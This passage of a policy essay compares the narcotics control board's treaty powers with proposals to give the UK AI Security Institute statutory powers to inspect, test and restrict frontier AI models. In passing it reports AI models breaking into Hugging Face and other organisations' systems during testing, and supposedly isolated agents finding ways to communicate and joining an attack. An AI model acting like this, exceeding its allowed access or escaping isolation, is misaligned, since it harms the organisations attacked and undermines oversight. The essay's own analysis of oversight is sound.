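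Decisions under Article 14 need two-thirds of the whole Board, or nine of its thirteen members, however many attend. The Board must invite the country concerned to send a representative to the meeting. If it publishes its decision, it must include the views of any members who disagreed and, if the government asks, the government's reply. These rules slow the procedure, but they make its findings harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few officials in Vienna.

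The article also limits the evidence on which the Board may act. In the 1961 version that Krishnamoorthy quotes, the information had to come from governments or UN organs. The present text adds the UN's specialised agencies and, if the Commission approves them, other intergovernmental bodies and international non-governmental organisations. It does not include newspaper investigations or whistle-blowers. The Commission consists of governments, so governments decide which outside groups can help to start a case against one of them.

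When a country seriously endangers the aims of the whole treaty, the Board can only recommend an embargo, even though it can trigger a binding export stop when a country imports 2 kg too much. This is probably because an embargo under Article 14 depends on the Board's opinion of a government's behaviour, and states were unwilling to bind themselves to act on an opinion. A 1953 protocol contained a mandatory embargo, but Krishnamoorthy reports that the idea had not won general acceptance, and the 1961 treaty left it out.

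The 1961 drafters did widen the embargo that the Board can recommend. Under the 1925 convention, the old board could suggest only that others stop selling drugs to a country, which is not much of a threat to a country that makes its own. The Board can now also recommend that others stop buying from it. Krishnamoorthy considered this a clear improvement because it exposed large manufacturing countries to a loss of trade. Bewley-Taylor and Trace (2006) report in *The International Narcotics Control Board* that the Board had never used the power.

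The 1925 convention included a modest duty to respond that has since disappeared. An exporting government that did not want to follow a recommended embargo could take the matter to the Council, and if it did, it had to tell the Board that it was not complying and, if possible, why. Article 14 now lets the country under threat go to the Council but places no duty on a party that ignores the recommendation. A drafter could easily restore the older rule, since it leaves the party free to refuse.

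### Weaker powers under the later conventions

The 1971 convention covers psychotropic substances, which include many medicines for epilepsy and mental illness. The 1988 convention covers trafficking and made the Board responsible for monitoring precursors, the chemicals traffickers make drugs from. Both conventions require governments to report some information, though less than the 1961 treaty does.

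| | 1961: narcotic drugs | 1971: psychotropic substances | 1988: precursor chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments must send | Estimates of need, annual statistics, quarterly trade figures | Annual statistics | Information on chemicals used in illicit manufacture |
| What governments send voluntarily | Little of importance | Assessments of need, consumption figures, quarterly trade figures for the more tightly controlled substances | Figures on legal trade and use, estimates of need for some chemicals |
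| What happens if a country exceeds its figure | A deduction the next year and possibly a binding export stop | No automatic consequence | No automatic consequence |
| What the Board can do about a defaulting government | Article 14, up to a recommended embargo | Similar steps, without the General Assembly | Request for information, call for remedial measures, notice to the parties and UN organs, but no recommended embargo |

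The system under the 1971 convention closely resembles the one for narcotics, except that the assessments of need are voluntary and rest on resolutions of the Economic and Social Council. Governments still send them, and INCB reports that by November 2024 every country and territory except South Sudan had submitted at least one. The Board considers that the system works well and has identified only one recent case in which psychotropic substances leaked from international trade to traffickers.

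Governments provide these assessments voluntarily, which suggests that a legal duty is not the only way to obtain information. But the assessments build on a compulsory system, because the 1971 convention requires annual statistics from every party, and import and export authorisations for its most tightly controlled substances. The voluntary assessments also go out of date. In 2024, 64 governments had not fully revised theirs for three years or more.

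Countries also often exceed their assessments for psychotropic substances. In 2023 the Board counted 310 cases of imports above the assessment, in 101 countries and territories. In the same year it contacted only 18 countries about possible excess trade in narcotic drugs. This suggests that governments keep closer to a figure when the treaty makes it binding, as it does for narcotic drugs, but the evidence is weak. The Board may not have written to every country with a narcotics excess, and some of the psychotropic assessments were probably too old to reflect ordinary medical use.

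The Board has the least formal power over precursors, and Bewley-Taylor and Trace describe its powers under the 1988 convention as "greatly reduced". Article 22 lets it ask a party for information, call for remedial measures and, if the party does not act, bring the matter to the attention of the other parties, the Council and the Commission. It cannot then recommend an embargo. Governments provide figures on their legal trade in these chemicals voluntarily and in confidence, which makes sense because the same chemicals are used in ordinary industrial products.

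The Board has nevertheless been useful here, mostly by passing information between governments that want it. In March 2024 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs followed the Board's recommendation to control two chemicals used to make fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, and the controls took effect that December. Three months later governments used PEN Online, the Board's system for warning each other of planned exports, to stop 3 tons of a newly controlled fentanyl precursor. The UN Information Service estimates that traffickers could have made 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl from it.

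Cooperation was enough in that case because nobody at either end wanted the shipment to reach traffickers. It would be less effective against a government that was protecting a chemical exporter.

### What the returns leave out

The UN Information Service says very little of the legal drug supply leaks into illegal markets, and credits the estimates and assessments for this. The claim calls for some caution because it comes from the Board's own side and covers only detected leaks. But Bewley-Taylor and Trace also write that the Board's oversight of the legal market is widely admired, and their view carries more weight than a press release because they sharply criticise its approach to illegal drugs. Traffickers may also be stealing fewer medicines because they have found it easier to make their own drugs.

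Illicit production is the largest gap. Governments must report their seizures and whatever area of opium poppy they can ascertain, but they cannot report laboratories they have not found. Synthetic drugs make this worse because, as INCB (2026) notes, they are relatively easy to make and conceal, and many of the chemicals involved have legitimate uses. Some new drugs are not on any treaty's lists, so they never appear in governments' mandatory reports. In 2024 the Board's network for sharing reports of trafficking handled nearly 25,000 incidents involving 850 of these new substances. Police and customs officers reported these incidents voluntarily.

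Governments can also get their estimates wrong, and the Board can establish that a country kept within its estimate without knowing whether the estimate was accurate. People in North America and Europe consume most of the world's morphine, while patients in many poorer countries go without. The Board rules out a shortage of raw materials as the cause and suggests that some countries' estimates do not reflect their medical needs. A country can import 5 kg against an estimate of 5 kg, file every form on time and still leave most of its cancer patients in pain. If the Board thinks the estimate is too low, it can publish a higher one, but it cannot make the health ministry buy the morphine.

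Much of this is probably due to incapacity rather than deceit. A ministry with two overworked pharmacists and no computer system will produce bad numbers however honest it is. The Board trained 1,462 officials from 154 countries in 2024, which may improve the data more than another stern letter would. But the Board says it is particularly concerned about the quality of data from major producing and manufacturing countries, which ought to have the capacity to report accurately.

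A government that wants to deceive the Board can easily do so by reporting that it acquired drugs for special purposes. These drugs raise the annual limit, provided that the government included them in its estimates, and the treaty forbids the Board to question them. In the worked example, the country had an excess of 15 kg. If its government had estimated 15 kg for special purposes and then reported acquiring that amount, the limit would have been 130 kg and there would have been no excess. States insisted on this exemption to protect government stocks, but it also allows a state to hide an excess of any size.

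The Board also loses track of drugs once they reach a pharmacy. The country's return records morphine tablets as consumed whether a pharmacist sells them illegally or a nurse gives them to a patient. A sharp rise in consumption might draw the Board's attention, but it would still need the national authorities to investigate, because only they can inspect the pharmacy.

The Board's own staff and experts can seldom check conditions inside a country for themselves. Under Article 14, the Board may propose that a government study a problem on its territory, but the government decides whether and how to do so. The Board can offer experts to help if the government asks for them and approves each one. Country missions also require consent and money, and the Board made none in 2024 because the UN was short of cash. It still received estimates and statistics throughout the year, which is an advantage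 of a system based on written reports. But the 1961 treaty left out the local inspections that the 1953 protocol had provided for, so a government can keep the Board's experts out of its warehouses and still meet all its reporting obligations.

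## The case for legal powers to inspect and to decide

Governments had tried to let experts check more than paperwork before the 1961 treaty. The Opium Protocol of 1953 provided for the Board's predecessor to conduct a local inquiry inside a country and impose a mandatory embargo on its opium trade, but the 1961 drafters left out both powers.

Article 11 of the protocol let the old board propose a local inquiry by a person or a committee, but the inquiry could not go ahead unless the government expressly consented. The embargo power was stronger. Article 12 let the old board declare publicly that a country was failing in its obligations, recommend an embargo, and eventually impose one. The other parties would then have had to stop trading opium with that country, even if they disagreed with the old board's reasons.

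Krishnamoorthy, who led India's delegation to the 1953 conference, wrote in 1962 that the protocol was "forged in a different atmosphere". Seventy-three states came to the 1961 conference, and the drafters wrote the new treaty "with the principle of universality always in view". They kept much of the protocol's system for controlling opium growing but dropped the inquiry and the embargo. The protocol did not enter into force until 1963, and the 1961 treaty began to replace it the next year.

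The protocol also allowed only seven countries to produce opium for export, so every other country that grew poppies had a separate reason to stay out. That makes the protocol weaker evidence that states will not accept strong powers. A national parliament also has less reason to worry about refusal, since a company cannot decline to ratify a statute, although it can keep its products out of the country.

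### Looking without ordering

Supporters of an inspection power want the expert body, rather than the party it monitors, to decide what the body needs to see. The events of July 2026 are a good argument for this. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber tests. It found that some of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Anthropic's account suggests that the models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, not because they deliberately escaped. That may well be correct, but Anthropic chose to look, selected the records to search and wrote the explanation, and a company that preferred not to look would have had nothing to disclose.

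The National Transportation Safety Board in the United States can investigate an accident without waiting for the airline to do so. By law, its investigators can enter any property where an accident has happened or wreckage lies, and inspect any record or facility related to the investigation. It can subpoena witnesses and documents, and a federal court can enforce the subpoenas. But it cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. It can only publish what it thinks caused the accident and recommend changes. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to the department, and must give reasons for refusing one, but is free to refuse. Regulators accept more of the Board's recommendations than they reject.

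The investigators also rely on cooperation. They invite the airline and the manufacturer to supply engineers who know the aircraft, but their rules exclude lawyers and anyone representing insurers or claimants. A manufacturer has good reasons to help, because it learns early what went wrong and the investigators could demand the records anyway. Legal powers and close technical work have coexisted here for decades, which is a fairly strong reply to the worry that a legal power would end the kind of work that OpenAI and Anthropic describe.

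The comparison with AI is limited, though, because an air accident is obvious to everybody, while people outside a company may never hear of a near miss recorded in its computer logs. An AI inspector would therefore need the right to inspect before anything had visibly gone wrong.

The United Nations Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture has a right of that kind under a 2002 protocol to the UN convention against torture. A state that ratifies the protocol agrees to admit the subcommittee to any place where the state holds people against their will. The subcommittee tells the state before it visits, but chooses which prisons and police stations to inspect. It may see all information on how the authorities treat detainees, and interview anyone it chooses in private. The state may object to a visit to a particular place only on urgent and compelling grounds of national defence, public safety,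 natural disaster or serious disorder there, and only while those grounds prevent the visit. The state may not punish anyone for talking to the subcommittee.

After the visit, the subcommittee sends the state a confidential report and publishes it if the state asks. If the state refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the subcommittee's strongest sanction is to ask the Committee against Torture, which monitors the main convention, to make a public statement or publish the report.

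"Without consent" here means that the state consents once, when it ratifies, and gives up the right to refuse individual visits. A government that tortures people can decline to ratify, and one that has ratified can still block inspectors in practice. In October 2022 the subcommittee suspended a visit to Australia after New South Wales refused to let it into places of detention there. The subcommittee could publicize the refusal, which embarrassed Australia, but it could not get in. A national inspector would be better off, because it could ask a court to enforce its right of entry.

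Some of the subcommittee's powers would suit an AI institute. An inspector could choose which models to test, including those a company uses only internally, and could talk to engineers in private, with a ban on retaliation. Former employees of AI companies told MPs that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives can stop staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. An inspector might learn more from an hour with such an engineer than from a week of tests on the finished model.

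### Amendments to give UK AISI legal powers

The British government did not originally plan to give UK AISI any of these powers. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether the government would grant the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), the minister who replied, wrote in *AI Security Institute* that the existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

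The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to tighten security rules for the networks behind essential services. Members of the House of Lords saw the bill as an opportunity to address statutory powers for UK AISI, and Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments on the subject. Mondaq links the amendments to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 AI agents took part after some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to exchange messages.

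One of the three appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would require digital service providers, including search engines and cloud services, to follow guidance from UK AISI and the data protection regulator when they manage the security risks of AI products they rely on. This would give the institute some influence over companies that use AI, but it would not let the institute enter a developer's offices or give it any models to test.

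Two other amendments on that list would give UK AISI more definite roles. The Bill exempts most small digital providers. Baroness Kidron proposed that a small provider should lose the exemption if the institute or the data protection regulator determined that its service posed a risk disproportionate to its size. Like the narcotics board's notice of excess imports, this would attach a legal consequence to an expert finding. Baroness Harding proposed that the institute could ask a digital provider for an interim report after a cyber incident. The provider would have to send it within 14 days and, if the incident was over, send a final report within a month of its full notification.

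The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), from early September, refers to a far more ambitious clause titled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". A body with all of those powers would be a regulator, even if it were called an institute, because it would set standards, look for breaches and act against offenders.

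Ministers were unenthusiastic about creating a new regulator in this Bill. They also resisted Lord Birt's proposal for an Office for Cyber Resilience, a single regulator that could recommend extending the rules beyond the Bill's 12 sectors.

### The government's October clause

The government's tone had changed by 12 October, when Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. He said that amendments to the Bill would deal with identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, and would ensure that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even incident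 reporting might apply only to the victims, such as a water company whose network an AI agent had attacked.

A week later the government tabled a new clause, and accounts of it differ a good deal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion article, says the government would have "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. On her reading, a developer could be covered just because an energy company or a data centre used its model, which would make the developer a critical supplier.

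The accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Telecompaper describes the purpose and Smith describes the means. A government that wants to know why an AI agent broke into a hospital's network will need the agent's logs and quite possibly the model. The power's reach in practice would depend largely on the secondary legislation, which ministers draft and Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend. Smith's complaint about scrutiny is therefore easier to defend than any firm claim about how widely ministers would use the power. In both accounts the government would hold the powers, so UK AISI would inspect companies only if ministers asked it to.

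An earlier set of government amendments to the same Bill would let a minister direct the operator of an essential service not to use a supplier's goods or services, or to remove them, if they created a risk to national security and the direction was necessary and proportionate. The supplier could be based abroad. The amendments would probably cover an AI model sold as a service, though the government did not write them for AI in particular. A minister could then keep a model out of Britain's power stations without giving its developer an order. The minister could also withhold the reasons on national security grounds and forbid the operator to reveal that the direction existed, so the public might never see the expert finding behind it.

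The Bill passed the Commons on 16 June 2026 and had its second reading in the Lords on 14 July. Peers began examining it line by line on 1 September, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Smith expected 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine the October clause.

### The Commons committee's plan

The committee of MPs that had questioned Narayan in July, since renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report praises UK AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but it finds that Britain still has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. It lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, of independent verification of safety claims, and of any power to restrict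 or halt deployment.

According to the report, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public body and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. An inspection power could deal with access and disclosure, but it would not resolve disagreements. Suppose UK AISI finds that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and the developer finds that it would not. A right to inspect would let the institute examine the developer's tests and argue its case better, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. The developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

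The committee therefore wants two separate bodies. UK AISI would go on supplying technical evidence. A new regulator would have legal powers to:

- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit the deployment of a system;
- suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

Developers of systems that the government designates as high-risk would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators what the Society for Computers & Law calls "meaningful access". Any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. This rule would address Maynard's complaint in July that UK AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

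The committee also wants the new rules to apply during development. This is probably the best argument for a power to decide, because some releases are irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall them. If a body could only report its findings afterwards, the government would learn of the risk too late to remove it.

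By convention, the government has two months to answer a report of this kind. Burnham's statement on 30 November, twelve days after publication, leaned towards international agreement. He called for four guardrails, including one that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. But at home he left access voluntary, asking the companies to be transparent and offering them UK AISI's help with evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

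### Giving a regulator the last word

The Ada Lovelace Institute had reached much the same conclusion in July. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises its argument that UK AISI has world-class technical capacity but no connection to regulatory action, which leaves a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identifies harm.

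The power to set conditions for release could matter more than the power to ban. A regulator that can only permit or forbid will hesitate to forbid a product that millions of people want. One that can set conditions would find it much easier to make a developer disable a model's ability to run programs before release, or delay publishing the weights until testers have tried to remove the safeguards.

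Others who want a regulator disagree about its scope. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes "patchy and confused" laws and many regulators with nobody to coordinate them. The committee is concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress as well as catastrophe. It wants one independent statutory body with power to set codes of practice and impose sanctions across the whole AI supply chain, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper on British AI policy, proposes a flexible regulator that would work from broad principles and cover only the most advanced AI development. This narrower body could draw directly on UK AISI's findings. A body that also had to judge whether software treats prisoners or job applicants unfairly would need different experts, because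 ministers have told UK AISI not to work on bias.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted to give the final decision to a minister. His amendment to the cyber Bill, supported by 11 MPs, would have let the Secretary of State shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) defines the trigger as reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse its use, and could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. The government did not endorse the plan, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Such a power could be used in an emergency at a British data centre, but not to stop a dangerous model running in Texas.

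The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already provides a fuller set of powers. It gives the European Commission a graduated set of powers to supervise general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents a developer must keep under the Act, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the Union, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The office can demand access to the model through the interface customers use or by other technical means, including access to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

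The Commission can enforce its requests with fines under Article 101. A developer that refuses access, gives misleading information or fails to take the requested measures can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Act as adopted in 2024 made these fines available from August 2026, so it is too early to know how the Commission will use them.

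Even so, the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and it gives the Commission no general power to pause training. The Commons committee's regulator would go further on both counts.

Opponents argue that such rules delay access to new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Late access can do harm when a model finds security flaws that attackers are also looking for. But Britain had no law on frontier AI at the time, so such a law cannot explain the 7%. The EU figure is four percentage points higher, and rules on privacy or competition may account for some of that difference. A regulator that could hold a model for months would probably cause more delay than these figures show, while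 one that could only inspect it would probably cause less.

### Fear of penalties

The most practical objection to these powers is that people tell an inspector less when the inspector can punish them. An engineer who might write "we have not tested this properly" in an internal message will hesitate if a regulator can read it and fine the company.

To address this worry, American law bars litigants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and leaves penalties to other agencies. Litigants can still use many of the facts that accident investigators uncover, and the aviation regulator can still act against an airline that broke the rules. But these protections let a witness treat the investigator as someone other than a prosecutor. The torture subcommittee offers confidentiality for a similar reason.

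The objection assumes that people speak freely when there is no regulator, but evidence from former AI employees suggests otherwise. An employer can punish candour too, through a contract or the loss of valuable shares, and has a stronger motive to do so when a frank answer would delay a product. A legal right to speak to an inspector in private would probably make staff more candid, even if it made the company's management less so.

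Drafters can also choose what to punish. A law could fine a developer heavily for concealing a near miss but not for the near miss itself, provided the developer reported it promptly and had not been reckless. Reporting would then be safer for the developer. The EU's Act, by contrast, fines developers both for withholding information and for breaking the substantive rules, so a developer that discovers its own breach may have to weigh one fine against the other.

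The objection is therefore a strong argument against letting UK AISI fine the companies it tests, but a much weaker one against giving it a right to see their models.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

A scientist can estimate how much an AI model raises the chance of a successful biological attack. Whether the public should accept that increase in return for better medicine is a political question, and a virologist has no special authority to answer it. If experts have the power to stop a release, they will end up answering that question, and voters will have no way to remove them.

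This is a good reason not to let an institute set its own thresholds, and the people who want a regulator largely agree. In August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute set out five tests for a British AI law, one of which was who decides what "safe AI" means (MLex, *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says*, 2025). The Commons committee gives that job to ministers, who answer to Parliament. UK AISI would supply the evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. The committee adds that companies and the public are entitled to know who set a limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it.

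If experts have no power over a release, the decision currently falls to the developer rather than to voters. Developers are also unelected, and each picks its own threshold even though its revenue depends on the decision.

The committee's division will be harder to keep than it looks, however. Sobel's private member's bill of September 2026 would ban "artificial superintelligence", which it defines as AI able to do serious damage to national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. If Parliament adopted that definition, someone would still have to judge whether a particular model meets it, and ministers would have to rely on experts for that. Politicians keep the decision for themselves only if the threshold they set is specific. For example, a minister could set a rule that no model may help an untrained person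 complete five specified laboratory steps, and a tester could check whether a model breaks it. If the rule were only that no model may pose "an unacceptable risk", the tester would have to decide which risks are acceptable.

Ministers may also set the threshold badly. A government that wants investment could choose one that no model ever crosses. Publishing the threshold and the evidence behind it would let Parliament see this happening, but would not prevent it.

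### Judging its own findings

The old objection to letting one body both set drug estimates and check them applies even more to a body that can impose penalties. If UK AISI had ordered a developer to withdraw a product in March, it would be reluctant to conclude in June that its tests had been wrong.

The proposed clause on UK AISI's "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" would have this problem. The EU's Act has it too, because the AI Office that evaluates models is part of the Commission that fines their developers. The Act offers some protection. A separate scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, outside experts can carry out the evaluation, and the developer has a right to be heard. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But a court will usually be better at checking whether the Commission followed procedure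 than whether it measured a model's hacking ability correctly.

Both the Commons committee and the accident investigators deal with the problem by separating the bodies, but this creates other problems. Few people can test an advanced model, and a regulator without such staff would have to accept UK AISI's findings without understanding them or hire people away from UK AISI. The gap the Ada Lovelace Institute describes between finding a risk and preventing it could also reappear between the two public bodies. UK AISI might report a dangerous model weeks before the regulator met to consider it.

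A duty to respond would help, but the 90 days that American law gives the Secretary of Transportation would be far too long for a model due out next week. A quicker method could be based on the narcotics treaty. Parliament could require a release to stop for, say, 14 days when UK AISI finds that the model has crossed a published threshold. The hold would then lapse unless the regulator confirmed it, so a different body would have to look at the evidence before the restriction could last.

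## Whether access lasts without a legal duty

Supporters of voluntary access doubt that a law would have obtained more for UK AISI. They can point to a minister's statement to the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Critics reply that whoever grants access can withdraw it, and some companies never granted it. In 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute, then a few months old, had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee considered this a breach of what developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit and asked the next government to name those developers. The attack on Hugging Face prompted the committee's current chair, Chi Onwurah, to write to Narayan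 on 4 September 2026, asking whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). By then Anthropic had released a model that UK AISI had not seen.

### A model for Americans only

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a group of approved partners, with looser safeguards than its public models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that the company let comparable American organisations test the model before release but did not let UK AISI do so. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of such testing.

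UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that nobody outside the United States had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* quotes the letter. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations".

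De Zoete wrote to Parliament that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". He did not complain about Anthropic. That may be a fair summary of the institute's position, but he had few other options. Anthropic had broken no law, and a director who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to play down losing it. If Anthropic had had a legal duty to give access, he could have told the committee that it was in breach.

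Anthropic has not explained its decision publicly. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

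The reports of this request rely on anonymous sources. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says that Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, and that neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters. An unnamed British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request was probably real, because sources in two governments gave matching accounts.

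The policy's scope is less certain. The American official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", yet UK AISI had tested Astra only weeks earlier. American agencies may have finished with Astra before the British received it, in which case the policy would only delay British access. Or the official may have presented a new policy as an old one.

Some later accounts call the request a ban, although Politico described a delay. A delay can have the same effect as a ban on pre-deployment evaluation, because a tester who receives a model after launch cannot get a flaw fixed before the public uses it. Both companies had launched their models before the story appeared.

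Mint treats Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 as compliance with the White House's request. The official's phrase about every new model would support that, but the launch came three weeks before Politico's report, and nobody has connected the launch to the request on the record. Anthropic's reason matters for the design of a mandate. If it acted on its own, it was no longer willing to work with UK AISI voluntarily. If it acted because the White House asked, it may have been as willing as ever, and a British law aimed at reluctant companies would have targeted the wrong party.

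The White House had already intervened in this way earlier in the year, when it asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House had no specific legal authority to do this, and that Anthropic could in theory have refused. The government's leverage was that it could make an already poor relationship worse.

### Access returns

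The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had changed its position, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Narayan confirmed the outcome the next day in his Imperial College London speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), saying that UK AISI was now evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

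Gemini 4 Argon is the only model he named, and it comes from Google, which was not one of the companies that the White House had reportedly asked to hold back. So the announcement does not establish that UK AISI had by then received anything new from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. But Narayan came close when he said that the government had spent the past few weeks working with Washington and the developers "to retain access", as quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, which suggests that access had been under threat.

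He mentioned talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. This partly supports voluntary arrangements, because a minister recovered access in weeks, faster than Parliament could have passed a law. But keeping a testing programme running this way is laborious. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was very confident about testing the latest models, but that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

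Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's, so it reflects when journalists found out. The uncertainty lasted six weeks, counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's speech. Anthropic launched models twice in that time, which suggests how much testing even a short interruption can prevent.

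### How governments behave under a duty to report

The narcotics board has a legal right to information from governments but doesn't receive all of it. About a quarter of governments had not submitted their 2023 narcotics statistics four months after the deadline.

UK AISI may have done as well as the Board without any law, which is a fair point in favour of voluntary agreements. But many of the missing returns probably come from small, overstretched ministries, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have enough staff to arrange a test. The quarter of returns that the Board doesn't receive is therefore poor evidence of how often a wealthy company would defy a statute.

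The Board's records are more useful for showing what a duty does after someone fails to comply. Because the treaty fixes which forms are due and when, the Board knows which are missing. It can publish the number, keep asking for the missing forms, and set its own estimate so that the system keeps working. UK AISI cannot calculate a comparable rate because no rule establishes which models it should have received. A British statute could also include a similar fallback. If a developer had not supplied a model by a set date, the institute would publish a notice that nobody independent had tested it.

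Voluntary reporting to the Board has lasted better than a sceptic might expect, although many governments have let their assessments for psychotropic medicines go out of date. Access to AI models could weaken in a similar way if a developer kept sharing its ordinary models but withheld the few that testers most need to see.

### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

A party that can comply but chooses not to is a harder test of a legal duty. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Under an agreement in force since 1974, Iran must declare its nuclear material and admit the agency's inspectors. In 2016, as part of its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, Iran also began applying an additional protocol that gave inspectors short-notice access to places it had not declared as nuclear sites. Iran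 never ratified the protocol and stopped applying it in February 2021, during a dispute over American sanctions.

Inspectors lost the additional access but continued to visit the enrichment plants under the older agreement for another four years. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left in early July. Some later returned to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor. In September Iran and the agency agreed on steps to resume inspections, but Iran renounced the agreement by the end of November. The agency reported that month that it had been unable for five months to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. It had earlier estimated the stock at about 440 kg enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

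Iran ended the access it regarded as voluntary, under the protocol, during a dispute over sanctions, but it kept allowing the access it owed under the binding safeguards agreement until after a war. This is only modest evidence that a legal duty makes access last, because the protocol was also more intrusive and any government would probably have dropped it first. After the war, the safeguards agreement remained in force and the agency could tell its governing board that Iran was not meeting its obligations, but inspectors still could not get to the uranium.

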